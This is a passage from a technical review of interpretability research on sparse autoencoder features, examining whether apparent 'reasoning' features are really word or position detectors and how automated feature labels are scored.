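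The classes seem to reflect a real difference between features. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the insertion test on the DeepSeek model and compared the results with a separate measure of how widely a feature's value depends on the tokens before it. In 73% to 84% of random pairs with one feature from each class, the context-dependent feature depended on a wider spread of tokens than the token-driven one. Chance should also have little effect on the classification. With 500 texts in each group, an insertion with no effect would usually give a $d$ within about 0.06 of zero, so even the best of eight methods would seldom reach 0.2.

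### Would a concept detector respond too?

A feature that detects doubt can only do so through words, and the tokens that activate it most will tend to be the ones that best express doubt. We should therefore expect a genuine feature to respond somewhat to inserted words.

The problem is worst for the most effective method, which was putting three tokens at the start of the text. Ma and colleagues give a breakdown for one configuration, Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 on the maths traces, where this method had the largest effect for 69.7% of features. These models read from left to right, so the activation at the inserted tokens doesn't depend on the passage that follows. If the tokens are "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", rethinking is a reasonable guess about what comes next, and a good rethinking detector might well activate. The scoring keeps the highest activation anywhere in the text, so the score is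 the same even if the feature stops activating three words later.

A better test would place the words after ordinary text, where the context can show that nobody is rethinking anything. Some of the eight methods do this, but the classification uses whichever method had the largest effect.

The experiment also lacked a control with unrelated words. Any three stray tokens at the start make a text odd, and a feature might respond to that oddity. I don't expect this to explain many effects above 0.8, but it could explain a good part of the weakly token-driven class.

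Cohen's d also doesn't measure how the response to inserted words compares with the response to real reasoning. For the same configuration, Ma and colleagues report average values of 416.5 on general text, 549.8 after insertion and 558.3 on reasoning text, which they describe as parity. But the medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap between the medians for general and reasoning text. A few features with very large values probably dominate the averages.

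### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to refute them. For each feature, Gemini received the top tokens and several passages that strongly activated the feature, with its value at each token. It used these to propose a hypothesis about what the feature detects, such as a sentence pattern, and to write two kinds of test case.

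A false positive is a passage without reasoning that still activates the feature. It counted as valid if the feature's value rose above half of its maximum on the reasoning traces. A false negative is a paraphrase of a strongly activating trace, meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording, and it counted as valid if the feature's value stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three valid ones of each kind, and then gave a verdict.

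None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations was judged a genuine reasoning feature, and 236 were judged confounds with high confidence. The eight other configurations add 126 features with the same result.

Some of the published counterexamples are convincing. Feature 4010 of Gemma-3-4B activates on "First, I need to" when the speaker is about to solve a word problem, and just as strongly when the speaker is about to wipe a table. It does not activate on a paraphrase that begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and contains the same calculation. Feature 444 activates on a passage about an editor marking up a page, apparently because the passage has many words like "sentence", "topic" and "paragraph".

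Other examples are weaker. In one of the supposedly non-reasoning passages for feature 14872, a speaker wants to find out whether a car's tyres are properly inflated, looks for the recommended pressure on the door and works out which tyre looks low. Most people would call that reasoning, and the General Inquiry dataset counts everyday decisions as reasoning too. The paraphrases have the opposite problem. Feature 491 activates when a speaker plans how to answer a question about the ethics of AI. One paraphrase that fails to activate it only states that ethical risks are greatest in data collection. A feature that detects planning should not activate on that paraphrase, because it no longer contains any planning.

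Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the test cases and judged the results, and the paper reports no human ratings of whether the paraphrases kept the reasoning. This seems to me the main weakness of this part of the study, and it would be easy to fix.

With enough attempts, a capable adversary could probably find a few failures for any feature, including a very good one. The search here was short, though. According to the paper's statistics, 31% of features fell in the first round, 75% within two rounds, and only three features reached the limit of ten. To fall in the first round, a feature has to fail on at least three of five false positives and three of five paraphrases, which doesn't look like an adversary scraping for rare exceptions. (These statistics cover 153 features, and the paper does not explain the difference from 248.)

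Even so, each feature either passes or fails. Three failures show that a feature is imperfect, but not how often it would be wrong on texts people actually write. Ma and colleagues also did not run the search on a feature whose meaning is undisputed, such as one for text in a particular language. If Gemini could also find such failures for that feature in two rounds, the score of 0 out of 248 would be much less informative.

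### Paraphrase tests with a scale

Lin and colleagues turned the paraphrase test into a graded measure with controls. For each passage that activates a feature, they recorded four values: on the original ($z_{\text{orig}}$), on a paraphrase of similar length, on the original's tokens in shuffled order, and on an unrelated prompt ($z_{\text{base}}$). The share of activation that a changed text retains is

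$$R(z) = \frac{z - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}},$$

and a feature's score is its median $R$ on paraphrases minus its median $R$ on shuffled texts. Suppose a feature reads 10 on the original, 2 on the unrelated prompt, 6 on the paraphrase and 4 on the shuffled text. It retains 50% under paraphrase and 25% under shuffling, for a score of 0.25. A pure word detector should score below zero, because shuffling keeps its word and paraphrasing may remove it.

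The median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent class. So the features less affected by inserted words are also more stable when the wording changes. Classifying features only as "genuine" or "confound" hides this difference.

A feature can also fail a paraphrase test for reasons that have little to do with meaning. In a TopK SAE, only the $K$ features with the largest values stay active on each input. A rewording that slightly lowers a feature's value can push it below this cutoff, which sets it to zero even though the activation has barely moved in that direction. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses paraphrases to study how features become less reliable as TopK SAEs scale, and whether a feature's closeness to the cutoff predicts its failure. Other SAEs also have thresholds, so it would help to report the feature's value before the threshold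 for each paraphrase that fails to activate it.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports features that survive paraphrase. It looked for features of five personality traits using 500 pairs of texts per trait, then had a language model paraphrase every text and repeated the selection. All five features passed again. The conscientiousness feature separated the texts strongly, activating on 349 that had the trait and 20 that lacked it. The openness feature passed with 208 against 113, so it was inactive on more than half of the texts that should have activated it and active on over a fifth of those that shouldn't have. The threshold for passing was a difference of 80 texts, far below the invariance that Ma and colleagues require. A general paraphrase may also leave in place the words a feature depends on, whereas the aim with Gemini was to remove them.

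The best evidence that features can pass this type of test comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*. Their "Mean-Chunk" SAE takes the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens as input, rather than the activation at one token. They looked for features that correspond to five types of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, and fixed each feature's detection threshold before testing it on rewritten passages.

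Wang and colleagues rewrote passages so that one set kept only the reasoning and another kept only its verbal cues. For example, they expressed backtracking without its usual cue as "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". Mean-Chunk features detected 66% of the backtracking passages that had no cue words, while features from two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%. They also report that Mean-Chunk features mostly did not activate on passages with only the cues.

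This supports Ma and colleagues' finding about ordinary SAEs, using a different model and procedure. It also partly supplies the missing control, because it shows that not every feature has to fail a rewriting test. However, one passage in three still went undetected. The researchers also compute the average over a passage themselves, so a feature of that average may not correspond to anything the model uses at a particular token.

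### Why sparsity might favour a stable cue

The theorem of Ma and colleagues gives a reason to expect word detectors. In its model, an activation combines a recurring direction of size $a$ with random variation of overall size $b$, and the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ removes every coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$. If the variation covers $n$ directions, each of its coordinates has a typical size of $b/\sqrt{n}$. With more directions, the typical coordinate gets smaller while the cutoff stays the same. The expected squared length that survives is exactly

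$$2b^2\left[(1+u^2)\bigl(1-\Phi(u)\bigr) - u\,\phi(u)\right], \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve, $\Phi(u)$ is the area under it to the left of $u$, and $u$ is the cutoff divided by the typical coordinate. For positive $u$, the area to the right, $1-\Phi(u)$, is always less than $\phi(u)/u$. Substituting that larger quantity makes most terms cancel and leaves the theorem's bound, $2b^2\phi(u)/u$.

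Take $\lambda/b = 0.5$, so the cutoff is $0.25b$:

| Directions of variation | Typical coordinate | Coordinates that survive | Bound on squared length kept | Exact value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $0.32b$ | 43% | 74% | 24% |
| 100 | $0.10b$ | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.24% |

If $a = b$, the recurring direction keeps 56% of its squared length in both rows. The exact value shows that the code already loses three quarters of the variation with ten directions, a loss the bound does not reveal.

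Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest coordinates. The expected share of the variation that survives is at most

$$\frac{K}{n}\bigl(2\ln(2n) + 2\bigr).$$

This is a loose bound. With $K = 10$, it stays above 100% until there are more than about 130 directions, so it rules nothing out with fewer.

The bigger difficulty is identifying what the recurring direction represents. Ma and colleagues describe it as a cue such as "wait", but the mathematics doesn't require it to represent a word. If the model had a single direction for rethinking, active whatever the wording, that direction would also recur across traces and survive for the same reason. The theorem shows that sparsity favours whatever stays constant over whatever varies. Whether the constant part is a word or a concept depends on how the model represents reasoning, which only experiments can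 settle.

The theorem fits Wang and colleagues' result. Averaging over a passage should cancel some of the token-to-token variation in wording, so any shared content would make up more of the average. This is my reading of the two papers together, and neither tests it.

### The steering results and the paper's own limits

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B. For each of the three features with the largest Cohen's d on the maths traces, they added the feature's direction at twice its maximum value, the same strength Galichin and colleagues used. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

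| Benchmark | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal in the abstract, and they write in a summary for general readers that changing the features has "little effect" on benchmark performance. Those descriptions seem inconsistent with a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, so 13.6% suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. The word "degradations" in the main text is more accurate. Without a random direction of the same size for comparison, the table can't show whether the damage came from these particular features or from changing the activations by so much.

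Little in the paper depends on this experiment, which Ma and colleagues call supplementary. They say that steering performance does not reliably show whether a feature encodes reasoning.

They also limit the main result to single features that someone selected by comparing two corpora, under the reading that each feature represents one thing. They allow that a feature might mix a cue with some reasoning, that reasoning might be spread over many features, or that a model might represent reasoning nonlinearly, in a form that no single direction captures. They add that the theorem leaves out how SAEs train and how a computation unfolds across layers and over the course of a text. They do not think their results make such features useless for controlling a model. They advise treating a difference between two corpora as a hypothesis, and trying to refute it with inserted words and paraphrases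 before naming the feature after a behaviour.

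## When a word or a position is the mechanism

Insertion and paraphrase tests require new texts for every feature. A check that takes less work uses existing activations to measure how much of a feature's activity comes from particular tokens. Ma and colleagues used two such measures to decide which layers to search for reasoning features.

### Counting the tokens behind a feature

Run a body of text through the model, add up the feature's values separately for each token in the vocabulary, and divide by the total. This gives each token $t$ a share $p_t$ of the feature's activity. One measure, token concentration, is the combined share of the feature's 30 top tokens. The other is the entropy of the shares,

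$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

which is low when a few tokens account for most of the activity and high when many tokens contribute.

Suppose 90% of a feature's activity falls on one token and 1% on each of ten others. The main token contributes $0.9 \times \log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.14$ bits and the ten others contribute $10 \times 0.01 \times \log_2 100 \approx 0.66$ bits, so the entropy is about 0.8 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally active tokens, which is easier to picture.

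| Feature | Share on top 30 tokens | Entropy | Equivalent number of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on one token, 1% on each of ten others | 100% | 0.8 bits | 1.7 |
| Evenly spread over 1,000 tokens | 3% | 10.0 bits | 1,000 |

In Gemma-3-4B, Ma and colleagues found the lowest concentration and the highest entropy in the middle layers. They concluded that single features for reasoning, if any exist, are most likely to be there. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that entropy keeps rising with depth in trained models, but not in models with random weights. The two studies therefore agree about early layers but not about late ones. They may disagree because they used different models, or because Heap and colleagues counted only the texts that most strongly activate each feature.

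### Why entropy is not abstractness

Heap and colleagues warn that entropy does not directly measure how abstract a feature is. A feature that activates equally on 64 colour words has an entropy of 6 bits, yet a list of those words could replace it.

The opposite error is also possible. A feature might activate only on the comma that closes a condition in a contract, as in "If the tenant fails to pay,". All its activity would fall on one token, so its entropy would be zero. But contracts contain many other commas, and the model has to combine information from the whole preceding clause to pick out this one. The feature could be a good detector of legal conditions that happens to activate at the end of them.

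An extreme case of the first error comes from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025), which studies features active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, it reports 21 such features that raise or lower the scores of next tokens beginning with a particular letter. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it most affects start with "R". A feature active this often almost certainly activates on many different words, so it would have high entropy even though its effect is purely a matter of spelling.

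Reporting the share of a token's occurrences on which the feature is active would also help. A "wait" detector is active on nearly every "wait", while the contract feature might be active on one comma in 500. Both have low entropy, but only the contract feature's activation depends on the context around the token.

A single word can also produce a very large statistical difference. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts in which one person hands an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. The model got 79.7% right. The feature that best separated failures from successes had a Cohen's d of 2.93, far above the averages for the reasoning features of Ma and colleagues. It was labeled "cryptographic keys" and barely activated unless the prompt mentioned one particular object, so it would be a mistake to read it as a feature for confusion or error. The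 word may still contribute to the model's failures, but the correlation cannot show whether it does.

### Features for a single word

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues tested whether features that detect only a word do little in the model. They examined 3.9 million features from six models, using three families of SAEs (groups that share a training recipe).

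The paper's main definition of a single-token feature uses the 20 tokens on which the feature has its highest values. The top value must exceed the next by at least 30% of the top value, and one complete word must account for at least 60% of the 20 tokens. Case and word endings do not matter, so the feature for "commenting" also responds to "comment" and "commented". In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualified.

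Average entropy was nearly the same for single-token features (2.23) as for the rest (2.28), even though 92% of a single-token feature's activity fell on its top word, against 34% for the others. This is probably because Cho and colleagues computed entropy over a feature's ten highest values instead of over words. The entropy of ten values is at most 2.30 in natural-log units, when all ten are equal, and both averages are close to that maximum. An entropy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states what it was computed over.

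#### Where they sit

In GPT-2 small, 91% of the single-token features were in the first layer. This makes sense because attention has mixed in little information from other words by then. In Gemma-2-2B, the features seemed to be spread across all 26 layers, with no layer holding more than 6% of them.

However, the Gemma counts come from a different method, which compares each feature's direction with the token embeddings and measures how much better the best-matching token fits than the second best. It selects features whose margin is above the 99th percentile for their layer, so it can never select more than 1% of a layer's features. This would produce a fairly even spread across layers in almost any model whose features resemble embeddings at every depth. The difference between GPT-2 and Gemma may be real, but these counts are poor evidence for it.

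#### What happens when they are removed

Cho and colleagues then subtracted each single-token feature from the residual stream wherever it was active, and measured the change in the model's score for the feature's own word as the next token. For comparison, they removed other features with similar activation values. Removing single-token features lowered the score significantly more than removing the comparison features in 178 of 208 layers, across seven pairings of a model with an SAE family. Of the 30 layers without a significant effect, 24 were in the smallest Gemma model, Gemma-3-1B.

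Most of the effects were small. With the GemmaScope family on Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature lowered the word's score by 0.02 on average in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 cuts the odds of the word by 23% if the other scores stay the same. The median drop was only 0.0024, but that is 40 times the median for the comparison features. Removal changed the score by more than 0.1 for 58% of features for numbers, 38% of those for function words and 13% of those for ordinary nouns.

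These numbers have a limited meaning because the score tests only whether removing the "Manhattan" feature at the word "Manhattan" makes the model less likely to write "Manhattan" again. The model probably uses the information that it has just read "Manhattan" mainly to predict other words.

Cho and colleagues found that removals in the first quarter of the layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption downstream as removals in the last quarter. But in a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, so part of this difference may come from adding up disruption over more layers.

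#### Differences between SAE families

Cho and colleagues put the most emphasis on their finding that a word's feature can matter in one SAE family and seem redundant in another. They checked the word's rank with the logit lens, which projects an activation onto the vocabulary to show which tokens it promotes. They counted a feature as redundant if the word's rank in the same layer stayed within twice its earlier value after they removed the feature.

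| SAE family | Models | Redundant features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GemmaScope | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 62% to 71% |
| GemmaScope | Gemma-3-1B | 91% |
| BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B | 68% |
| LlamaScope | Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-8B | 96% to 98% |

According to the abstract, the contrast with LlamaScope holds on the same base model, but the full-depth experiments use LlamaScope only on the two Llama-type models and the other two families only on Gemma. The difference could therefore come from the models. Removing a LlamaScope feature on Llama-3.1-8B also lowered the word's score by 1.8 on average in layer 1, far more than removing a typical Gemma feature did. A word that leads by a wide margin can lose that much and keep its rank even without a backup.

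The comparisons within one model are more convincing. For 627 pairs in which a GemmaScope feature and a BatchTopK feature detect the same word in the same layer, removing the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers nearly twice as much as removing the GemmaScope feature. In one striking example, removing one of the features for "al" (as in "et al.") in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B lowered the score by 0.38, while removing the other lowered it by 2.72.

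Even within one type of SAE, the size of an ablation effect depends partly on how many features can be active per token. In layer 1 of the same model, the average drop was 0.152 when the SAE could use 25 features per token and 0.036 when it could use 100. With more active features, the SAE can presumably divide the information about a word among several of them, so removing one does less harm.

In nearly all the settings, features that detect only a word measurably affect the output. A change in behaviour after ablating a feature is therefore not evidence that the feature represents something more abstract than a word.

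### Features that track a place in the text

Position is harder to notice than a word because nothing on the page marks it. Sun and colleagues looked for features that track position among the frequently active features of Gemma 2 2B. In 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, they measured how strongly the model's activations pointed along each feature's direction. They then compared this value with the distance from the start of the passage, the last newline and the last full stop, and counted a rank correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4 as position tracking.

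Features that track distance within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while features that track distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model. The paragraph features largely ignored extra newlines that the researchers inserted for formatting, which suggests that they track real paragraph breaks rather than newlines themselves.

Features that track token position could be mistaken for semantic ones. If honest answers in a dataset average 40 tokens and deceptive ones 200, a feature whose value rises with distance from the start will reach higher values on the deceptive answers. A researcher who scores each text by the feature's highest value may well call it a deception feature. Similarly, a feature that activates only on the first token of a text will perfectly separate complete reasoning traces from ordinary texts cut from the middle of web pages.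 Its activating examples will show words such as "Okay" and "First", so "beginning to reason" will look like a good label.

The tests for word detectors do not catch a feature that fires on the first token of a text. Such a feature has high entropy on varied text, since texts begin with many different words. It survives paraphrase, because a paraphrase also has a first token. Inserting "wait" into the middle of a text has no effect on it. A researcher can expose it by putting neutral text in front of the passage and checking whether the activation moves with the content or stays at the beginning.

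Sun and colleagues also found features whose apparent meaning depends on the text. Two features in layer 12 point in nearly opposite directions. In one passage, they seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers strengthened one of the two, the model's continuation moved towards the topic that feature had accompanied earlier in the passage.

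A language model classified each continuation by which of the two features it resembled. The result was inconclusive in 4% of cases when the model's examples came from the same passage, and in 71% when they came from elsewhere. One explanation is that the two features track which of the passage's topics is current, so any label based on a single passage would fail on the next. Sun and colleagues concede that the features might instead represent a general property that is hard to name, and they explain fewer than half of the frequently active features they studied.

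### How models keep track of who loves what

For some tasks, position and word identity are exactly what the model should use. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied one of them, called entity binding. After reading "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", the model has to answer "What does Tim love?" They describe three ways it could find the answer:

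- The positional mechanism works out that the question concerns the fourth clause, and retrieves the drink or food from that clause.
- The lexical mechanism keeps the name "Tim" and retrieves whatever goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism keeps a pointer to the answer, "tea", and follows it back to that word.

Models that read from left to right need something like the reflexive mechanism to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" The name "Tim" comes before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" cannot contain information about tea. Instead, the activation at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when "tea" appears in the question.

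#### Inputs that separate the mechanisms

On an ordinary question, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with interchange interventions, copying in the last token's activation from a second text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Its correct answer is "pie". After the copy, the model finishes answering the original question with a state that belongs to the new one:

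| Information in the copied state that the model uses | Answer in the original text |
| --- | --- |
| Position: the second clause | jam |
| Word: the name "Ann" | ale |
| Pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| None | tea |

If the model answers "pie" in this design, the copied state could contain the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the original. When they copied the state from just before the model retrieves its answer, the model did not output "cod", as expected if the state contains a pointer, since the original has no "cod" to point to. When they copied the state from one layer later, the model did output "cod", which also rules out the explanation that it never outputs answers missing from the text.

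#### How the mix changes

Earlier studies with two or three clauses had explained the model's behaviour by position alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of clauses from 3 to 20 in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Position remained reliable for the first and last clauses at every length, but its influence on the middle clauses shrank as the number of clauses grew.

With 20 clauses, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the right position, which suggests that the positional signal was imprecise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms gave much sharper signals. In clauses with three entities, the model relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first, relied more on the lexical one when it came last, and used both when it was in the middle. The overall pattern held in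 nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

To test whether the three mechanisms together are enough, the researchers wrote a formula for the score of the answer in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that position, word and pointer pick out. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ varies with the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of only one clause. The researchers fitted the weights $w$ and the width to the results of interchange interventions on Gemma-2-2B, then compared the predicted probabilities with the model's on held-out combinations. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

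| Explanation | Answer first in clause | Answer second | Answer third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

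Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasize the gap between the full formula, which averages 0.95, and exact position, which averages 0.44. Exact position is a weak baseline because it gives every other clause a probability of zero, and it does worse than assuming nothing. Blurred position is a fairer baseline and closes more than half of the gap on average, but the word and the pointer still add a good deal.

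The mix also depends on how much other text surrounds the clauses. When the researchers put filler sentences between the clauses, the results stayed much the same at first, even with ten times as many tokens. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more blurred. By 10,000 tokens of filler, position was almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

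#### What counts as a surface cue

"The second clause" is a high-level variable, even though a clause number sounds like the sort of cue that interpretability researchers try to rule out. Many different wordings share that position, and the model uses it to choose its answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the wording in two of their tasks, using 12 ways to phrase each clause, the mix of mechanisms did not change.

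Some features should not be invariant to wording. For example, a mechanism that responded the same way after someone replaced "Ann" with "Joe" would give wrong answers. If a researcher had labelled a feature for the second clause "deception", position would be a confound, but the same feature would be a correct explanation of how the model identifies what Ann loves.

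## Automated labels as evidence

Whether a word or a position counts as a confound depends on the feature's label. Automated labels come with scores, and papers often cite a high score as evidence that the label is right. The strength of that evidence depends on which texts were used to compute the score.

### How a feature gets its label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline whose steps most later work shares. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each SAE feature was active. A second language model, the explainer, was given 40 activating passages per feature, with the activating tokens and their values marked, and wrote a short label. A third, the scorer, used the label to predict which passages in a new mix activated the feature.

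The label depends on which passages the explainer model is shown. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the strongest examples, the labels were concise and specific but did not cover many of the weaker activations. When they sampled evenly from strong to weak, some labels became too broad to be useful. Each passage was only 32 tokens long, or about 25 words, and they expected the pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer contexts. This is a problem for a label like "deception", because a passage that short is rarely enough to show that someone is deceiving anyone.

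The explainer's input also contains no passages where the feature is inactive. If someone hesitates and writes "wait" in all 40 passages, the input provides no evidence for choosing between the labels "hesitation" and "the word 'wait'".

### What each score rewards

The oldest score is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. GPT-4 read a neuron's label and predicted the neuron's value at every token of some test passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had labels that scored 0.8 or more. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and a label scores well when it identifies the right tokens and how strongly the neuron responds to each one.

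Paulo and colleagues proposed scores that take less compute and treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

| Score | The scorer's task | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
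| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Predict the value at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Pick the passages that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Pick the passages with the right tokens marked | $676 | 0.69 |

(The costs assume 100 passages per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.)

Detection is less strict than fuzzing because a label can score well by describing the right kind of passage, even if it is wrong about the token. Fuzzing scores depend on the tokens, so a label with the right tokens but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

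People rated how well 81 labels fitted particular passages. Agreement with people is reassuring in general, but it doesn't help show that "hesitation" is the wrong label for the "wait" detector, because someone who reads "Wait, that sign is wrong" would probably accept that label too.

Another way to score a label is to have a language model write new texts from it and check whether they activate the feature. These texts could include cases that the corpus lacks, but a model asked to write about hesitation will mostly write typical examples, many of which contain "wait".

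### The same label at 94% and at 0%

Suppose a feature is active on the word "wait" and nothing else, and the explainer labels it "hesitation". A researcher collects 100 passages in which someone hesitates, 90 of which contain the word, and 100 random passages, 2 of which contain it. The label correctly predicts whether the feature is active in 90 of the first group and 98 of the second, so it scores 188 out of 200, or 94%.

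The researcher then collects 100 hesitations that don't use the word "wait" ("hold on", "hmm, let me look at that again") and 100 passages that use "wait" in another sense, such as waiting for a bus.

| Test passages | Feature active on | "Hesitation" correct | "The word 'wait'" correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 hesitations | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 100 random passages | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| 100 hesitations without "wait" | 0 | 0 | 100 |
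| 100 other uses of "wait" | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The label scores 0% on the new passages, though neither the feature nor the label has changed. If these hard passages make up a tenth of the test, the overall score is 85%, and if they make up half, it is 47%.

Detection draws its positive passages from the feature's own activations, so they all contain "wait". The label will do badly if the corpus is full of passages about bus stops, as it should, but in a corpus of reasoning traces nearly all the positives will look like hesitation. Hesitation without the word can appear only among the randomly chosen negatives. If one random passage in 1,000 contains such hesitation, a sample of 100 negatives has a 9.5% chance of including any, and a single one would lower the score by half a percentage point.

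Scoring the narrower label on the same passages would help even without hard cases. A score of 94% for "hesitation" looks much less impressive if "the word 'wait'" scores 100%.

### The first strict test

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons on texts chosen to expose errors. They sampled 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, whose labels should have been the best available. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each in a sentence. Huang and colleagues then searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the label.

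On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fit their labels, and only 50% of the strings that activated a neuron fit its label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels were still informative, since the F1 score, which combines both error rates, was 0.56, against zero for labels paired with neurons at random. But the F1 score was almost uncorrelated with the simulation score (-0.1). All 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, which would weaken any correlation, so this result is little evidence about labels with low simulation scores.

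Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high simulation score. Bills and colleagues had computed the score on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five at random. Take a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the label "years 2000 and 2001". If a share $p$ of passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that the test includes even one is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

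With one passage in 1,000, that is 0.5%, so the label would almost always look perfect although half of it is wrong.

They also tested whether the neurons with a given label do what the label implies. They grouped labels into common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, and chose tasks that depend on each, such as naming a country's capital. Then they ran interchange interventions on the best-labelled neurons, replacing their activations with those from another input, and checked whether the answer changed to match that input.

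For most tasks, selecting neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as selecting them at random. Labels for numbers did better than chance but far worse than choosing the neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant tokens. The labels' poor performance therefore can't be blamed on neurons being a poor unit of analysis, because selecting by correlation found better groups of neurons that the labels missed. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer as predicted.

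### Scores for what the feature does

Later work added a score for effects on the output. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) combine four scores in *FADE* and consider them necessary and sufficient for judging whether a label fits.

- **Clarity** compares the feature's values on texts that a language model wrote from the label with its values on random natural texts. It is the absolute value of $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$, so 0 is guessing.
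- **Responsiveness** is the same quantity for natural texts, which a language model has rated for whether they express the concept. The calculation leaves out texts with a "partly" rating.
- **Purity** uses the same rated texts and measures how consistently the feature's strongest activations fall on the concept. Unrelated texts with high values lower it.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether steering with the feature makes the model write about the concept.

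For faithfulness, the model continues random texts while the researchers multiply the feature's value by several different factors. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the feature at zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest share at any factor, the score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}.$$

If hesitation appears in 2% of continuations with the feature at zero and in 30% at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.28/0.98, or about 0.29. Using the best factor biases the score upward. Puri and colleagues also note that the score does not measure whether the steered text still makes sense, and that it cannot capture a neuron's suppression of a concept.

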